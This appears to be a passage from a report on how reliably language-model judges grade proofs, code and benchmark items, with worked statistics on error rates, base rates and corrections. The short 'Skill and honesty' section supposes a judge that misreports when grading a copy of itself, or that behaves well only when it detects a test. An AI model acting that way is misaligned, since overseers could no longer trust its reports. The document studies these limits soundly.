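These judges are old, and none was a large reasoning model. In the Open Proof Corpus, the reasoning model o4-mini gained much more from comparing its own attempts at proofs. The code result in particular may not hold for newer judges.

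### From benchmark scores to training

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts how well reward models perform in use. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. The factuality subset was the best single predictor, and the mathematics subset predicted results in both mathematics and code. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, the program-checked test on which the JETTS judges failed to help.

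This high correlation is good evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, but it was easier to get because the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent. The benchmark may be less helpful for choosing between two of the best models. The correlation also doesn't show that any of the reward models beat the default answer.

The link between benchmark scores and training results was much weaker. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, which began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the model's average to around 60.

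Some reward models with top benchmark scores did worse than these. They had been built from a different version of the model than the one in training, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Other benchmarks did not reveal this either. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model, instead of using the highest-scoring one as is. The experiments tested reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about judges that write out a verdict.

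### Skill and honesty

All of these studies measure how well a judge identifies good answers in a test. They don't show that it would report its findings honestly when it had a reason not to, such as when grading a copy of itself or work that affects its own future. A judge that could tell it was being tested might also behave well during the test and differently elsewhere.

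## Using the results to sort tasks

A team that wants a language-model judge to do some of its grading may have to rely on published scores alone. These scores come under headings such as "mathematics" or "safety", and one heading can cover both tasks the judge grades well and tasks it grades badly.

### Why the usual categories are too coarse

Labels such as "mathematics" and "safety" are too broad for sorting tasks by how reliably models judge them. Mathematics includes checking a short answer against a correct key, which is easy even for older judges, and grading university proofs, where the strongest judge in QEDBench passed 38% of the flawed ones. Even "proofs" is too broad, since some judges mark too generously in combinatorics and others too harshly in complex analysis. In safety, a judge that recognises refusals almost perfectly may still be poor at spotting harm in an answer that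 complies with the request.

A judge's reliability also depends on the subject and on the model that wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Youden's J, the share of good answers that a judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0.

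| Judge | Subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Those two figures each have a margin of error of about ±0.15, but the gap between the two models is too large to be explained by chance.

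### Five narrower questions

The answers to these questions probably say more about a judge's reliability than the name of the category does.

| Question about the task | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Is there a reference answer? | An expert's answer made GPT-4o far better at grading questions it had failed itself |
| Can a program check part of it? | GPT-4 did well on LLMBar's trick pairs, but fell slightly below chance when a mechanical constraint decided the winner |
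| How close are the answers? | Swapping the order changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts over three times as often when one model wrote both answers as when models of very different strength did |
| Do experts agree? | On patches at Google, the judge did better where the engineers had agreed from the start |
| Which error is more common? | Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly erred by accepting invalid patches at Google, while GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting correct small programs |

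A tutoring company might have three tasks that it calls mathematics. The first is checking whether a student found that 360 has 24 divisors. A program can check nearly all of the answers against a key, so a judge is useful only for answers in an odd format. The second is grading proofs that only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors. No program can grade a proof in ordinary language, and a judge is likely to pass some flawed proofs, so the company should first test the judge on its own students' proofs. The third is choosing the clearer of two correct explanations. Teachers may disagree about which is clearer, so the judge's choice is more like another opinion than a check.

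### How the base rate changes a verdict

Gonzalez and colleagues report that experts passed 67.7% of the proofs in QEDBench, while GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs and 38.0% of the flawed ones. The share of valid proofs that it passed follows from these figures:

(0.741 − 0.323 × 0.380) ÷ 0.677 = 0.913, or about 91%

The same arithmetic works for DeepSeek-V3. The paper gives both of its error rates, which imply that it passed 72.2% of all proofs, matching the published figure. The 9% false rejection rate derived for GPT-5.2 Pro is below DeepSeek-V3's 12.3%, which the paper reports as the highest of the seven judges.

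About one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted was therefore flawed. The next table applies its two error rates to 1,000 proofs at other base rates.

| Valid proofs | Accepted | Flawed among the accepted | Rejected | Valid among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 487 | 304 (62%) | 513 | 17 (3%) |
| 50% | 647 | 190 (29%) | 353 | 43 (12%) |
| 67.7% | 741 | 123 (17%) | 259 | 59 (23%) |
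| 90% | 860 | 38 (4%) | 140 | 78 (56%) |

If only 20% of the proofs are valid, most of the ones the judge accepts are flawed, but nearly all its rejections are right. A team could let the judge discard proofs and have people read the 487 it accepts, though this would lose 17 valid ones. If 90% are valid, the judge's acceptances can be trusted, but more than half of its 140 rejections are mistakes, so people should read those instead.

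Base rates this far apart occur within a single field. In graph theory, experts passed 15.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 89.5% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. If GPT-5.2 Pro judged these proofs with its overall error rates, about 69% of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 proofs it accepted would be flawed, compared with about 5% of the Gemini 3.0 Pro proofs. These estimates are rough, because there were only 19 graph theory problems and the judge's error rates on them may differ from its overall ones.

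### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

GPT-5.2 Pro's verdicts match the experts' on about 82% of the proofs. That sounds respectable, but two thirds of the proofs are valid and the judge is good at passing those. Youden's J gives its performance on flawed proofs equal weight:

J = 0.913 − 0.380 = 0.53

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) ÷ 2 = 77%

Collot and colleagues favour J because it is also the factor by which a judge shrinks real differences between models. If one model's proofs are valid 10 points more often than another's, the gap measured with GPT-5.2 Pro as the judge will be about 5.3 points, as long as its error rates are the same for both models. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J and is easier to read.

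Accuracy and balanced accuracy are not enough to decide which judge to use. In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges see 1,000 answers, of which 200 are violations. Judge A catches 50 violations and raises 20 false alarms, while Judge B catches 40 and raises none. B has higher accuracy (84% against 83%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (61% against 60%). Collot and colleagues say that A is the better judge, but a team that has to investigate every alarm could reasonably prefer B. B may even be better for comparing models, which is the use they have in mind, because its reports contain less random noise. At this rate of violations, a team using A would need about a third more answers to detect the same difference between models.

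Balanced accuracy is still a better default than accuracy. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the best ranker of models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% when choosing by accuracy.

### High agreement, few bad items caught

The gap between agreement and usefulness can be much larger when bad items are rare. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied BLiMP, a test of paired English sentences, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. People had checked 348 pairs, and in 19 the intended sentence did not win a majority. Tang and Qu asked whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna could find those bad pairs.

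When choosing the better sentence in each pair, the models agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 93% for a panel of five people and 87% for one person. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the bad pairs, while one person caught 47%. The models seldom disagreed with the benchmark's labels, which is enough to score well when nearly all the labels are right. The published results imply a J of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for the models, compared with 0.3 for one person.

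When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught more of the bad pairs, between 38% and 52%, but they also flagged many more good ones. On BLiMP and a similar test in Quebec French, other language models scored 19 points lower on good pairs that Gemini flagged than on good pairs it accepted. Removing everything Gemini flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing pairs at random, though it barely changed their ranking. A team that cleaned a benchmark this way would lose some of the items that best reveal what models get wrong.

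### How many bad items a local test needs

A local test starts with a random sample of the work that the judge will grade. People label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team then counts both kinds of error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that developers rarely use separate labels for improving a judge's prompt and for testing it. Reusing labels makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

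The number of bad items determines how precisely the team can measure false acceptance. An approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of bad items)

If the true rate is 38%, as for GPT-5.2 Pro, 19 bad items give a margin of 22 points either way, too wide to be much use. A margin of 10 points requires 91 bad items, and a margin of 5 points requires about 360. To find 91 bad items, the team has to label about 280 items if a third of the work is bad, or about 1,800 if 5% is bad.

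For a simpler test, a team that needs a false acceptance rate below 5% can run the judge on 59 randomly chosen bad items. If the judge rejects them all, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, because a judge with a 5% rate would reject all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If the judge accepts any of them, the team needs a larger sample.

Someone who will use only the accepted answers can save effort by labelling a random sample of just those. If 17 of 100 accepted proofs are flawed, the share of flawed proofs among all accepted ones is 17%, give or take 7 points. That estimate is enough for this user, although it doesn't measure the false acceptance rate and will change if the base rate does.

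In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having the judge rate every item and people rate a subset, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. For proofs, that could mean collecting more human ratings in combinatorics than in a field where the judge predicts the experts' ratings well.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

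The pass-rate formula in the first section can be turned around to recover the true rate:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ J

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, corrects a pass rate for the judge's errors. Suppose a team labels 100 valid and 100 flawed proofs, and the judge passes 91 of the valid ones and 38 of the flawed ones. The judge then passes 60% of several thousand proofs by a new model. The estimated share of valid proofs is (0.60 − 0.38) ÷ (0.91 − 0.38), or about 42%.

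The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for that figure runs from about 30% to 53%. Grading more proofs with the judge would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. They also suggest assigning more labels to the kind of item that adds more uncertainty. Here their rule would assign about 116 labels to flawed proofs and 84 to valid ones, but this would cut the margin of error by only about half a percentage point.

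Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is unusually favourable. The judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected pass rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. If half of the answers were good, it would take over 600 labels to get an interval that narrow with the same judge.

### When people alone do better

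The team could instead have used its 200 labels on a random sample of the new model's proofs and ignored the judge. The margin would then be about 7 points either way instead of 11. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right on at least 85% of each, a J of about 0.71, for the corrected judge to give a smaller margin than the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

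Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. It starts with the human result on the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust for an unlucky draw:

estimate = share of good answers in the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The weight is smaller for a worse judge, so a useless one has almost no effect. In the example, the best weight would cut the margin from about 7 points to 6, as much as roughly 80 extra labels would. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls between the two, at 0.28. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

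Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction when agreement is high. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding peaked when agreement between the judge and people was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small bias is more likely to reach statistical significance when the judge's scores are less noisy.

The two corrections rest on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works when the labelled sample has a different base rate from the new answers, provided that the judge's error rates haven't changed. Fiedler shows that correction can make a comparison worse when those error rates differ between the models being judged. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates widened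 that gap to 33 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels between them. This check can catch a case like biology, but it can't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were nearly equal. As with the coding agents, it is safer to label a fresh sample of each model's answers.

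### Starting estimate or no evidence at all

Some researchers think that only a test on the intended task should count. *JUDGE-BENCH* advises validating judges on each task before using them, and *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) asks for separate evidence on the exact configuration and set of tasks. Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge can agree well with people on one benchmark and fail on different data. Fiedler's biology results support this view, since nobody could have predicted them from the same judges' results in mathematics.

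The strongest argument for relying on benchmarks over local tests is that local tests are often tiny. If a judge accepts one of 10 bad items, its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A benchmark with hundreds of bad items from a similar task may be a better guide, even though it measures something slightly different. General ability also carries over between tasks to some extent. Norman and colleagues found that judges' ranks changed a lot between benchmarks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all of them.

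*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check labels on products sold online, combines the two approaches. A model must first reach a minimum score on a general benchmark, such as an average of 70% on LiveBench. It must then pass an internal test on the actual task, answer identical prompts consistently and keep to the required format. The paper compares this to hiring a human auditor, who needs both a general qualification and knowledge of the subject.

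A published score is most useful for deciding which judges to test and how many labels to collect. A company that can tolerate 5% false acceptance has little reason to try GPT-5.2 Pro on university proofs with QEDBench's set-up, where the rate was 38%. School proofs may be easier to judge, and a company that works with them could check this by testing the judge on its own sample. If the judge accepted two of 60 flawed school proofs, the 95% confidence interval for its false acceptance rate would run from about 0.4% to 11.5%. That would rule out a rate of 38% on the company's proofs, but the company would need to test more flawed proofs to show that the rate is below 5%.
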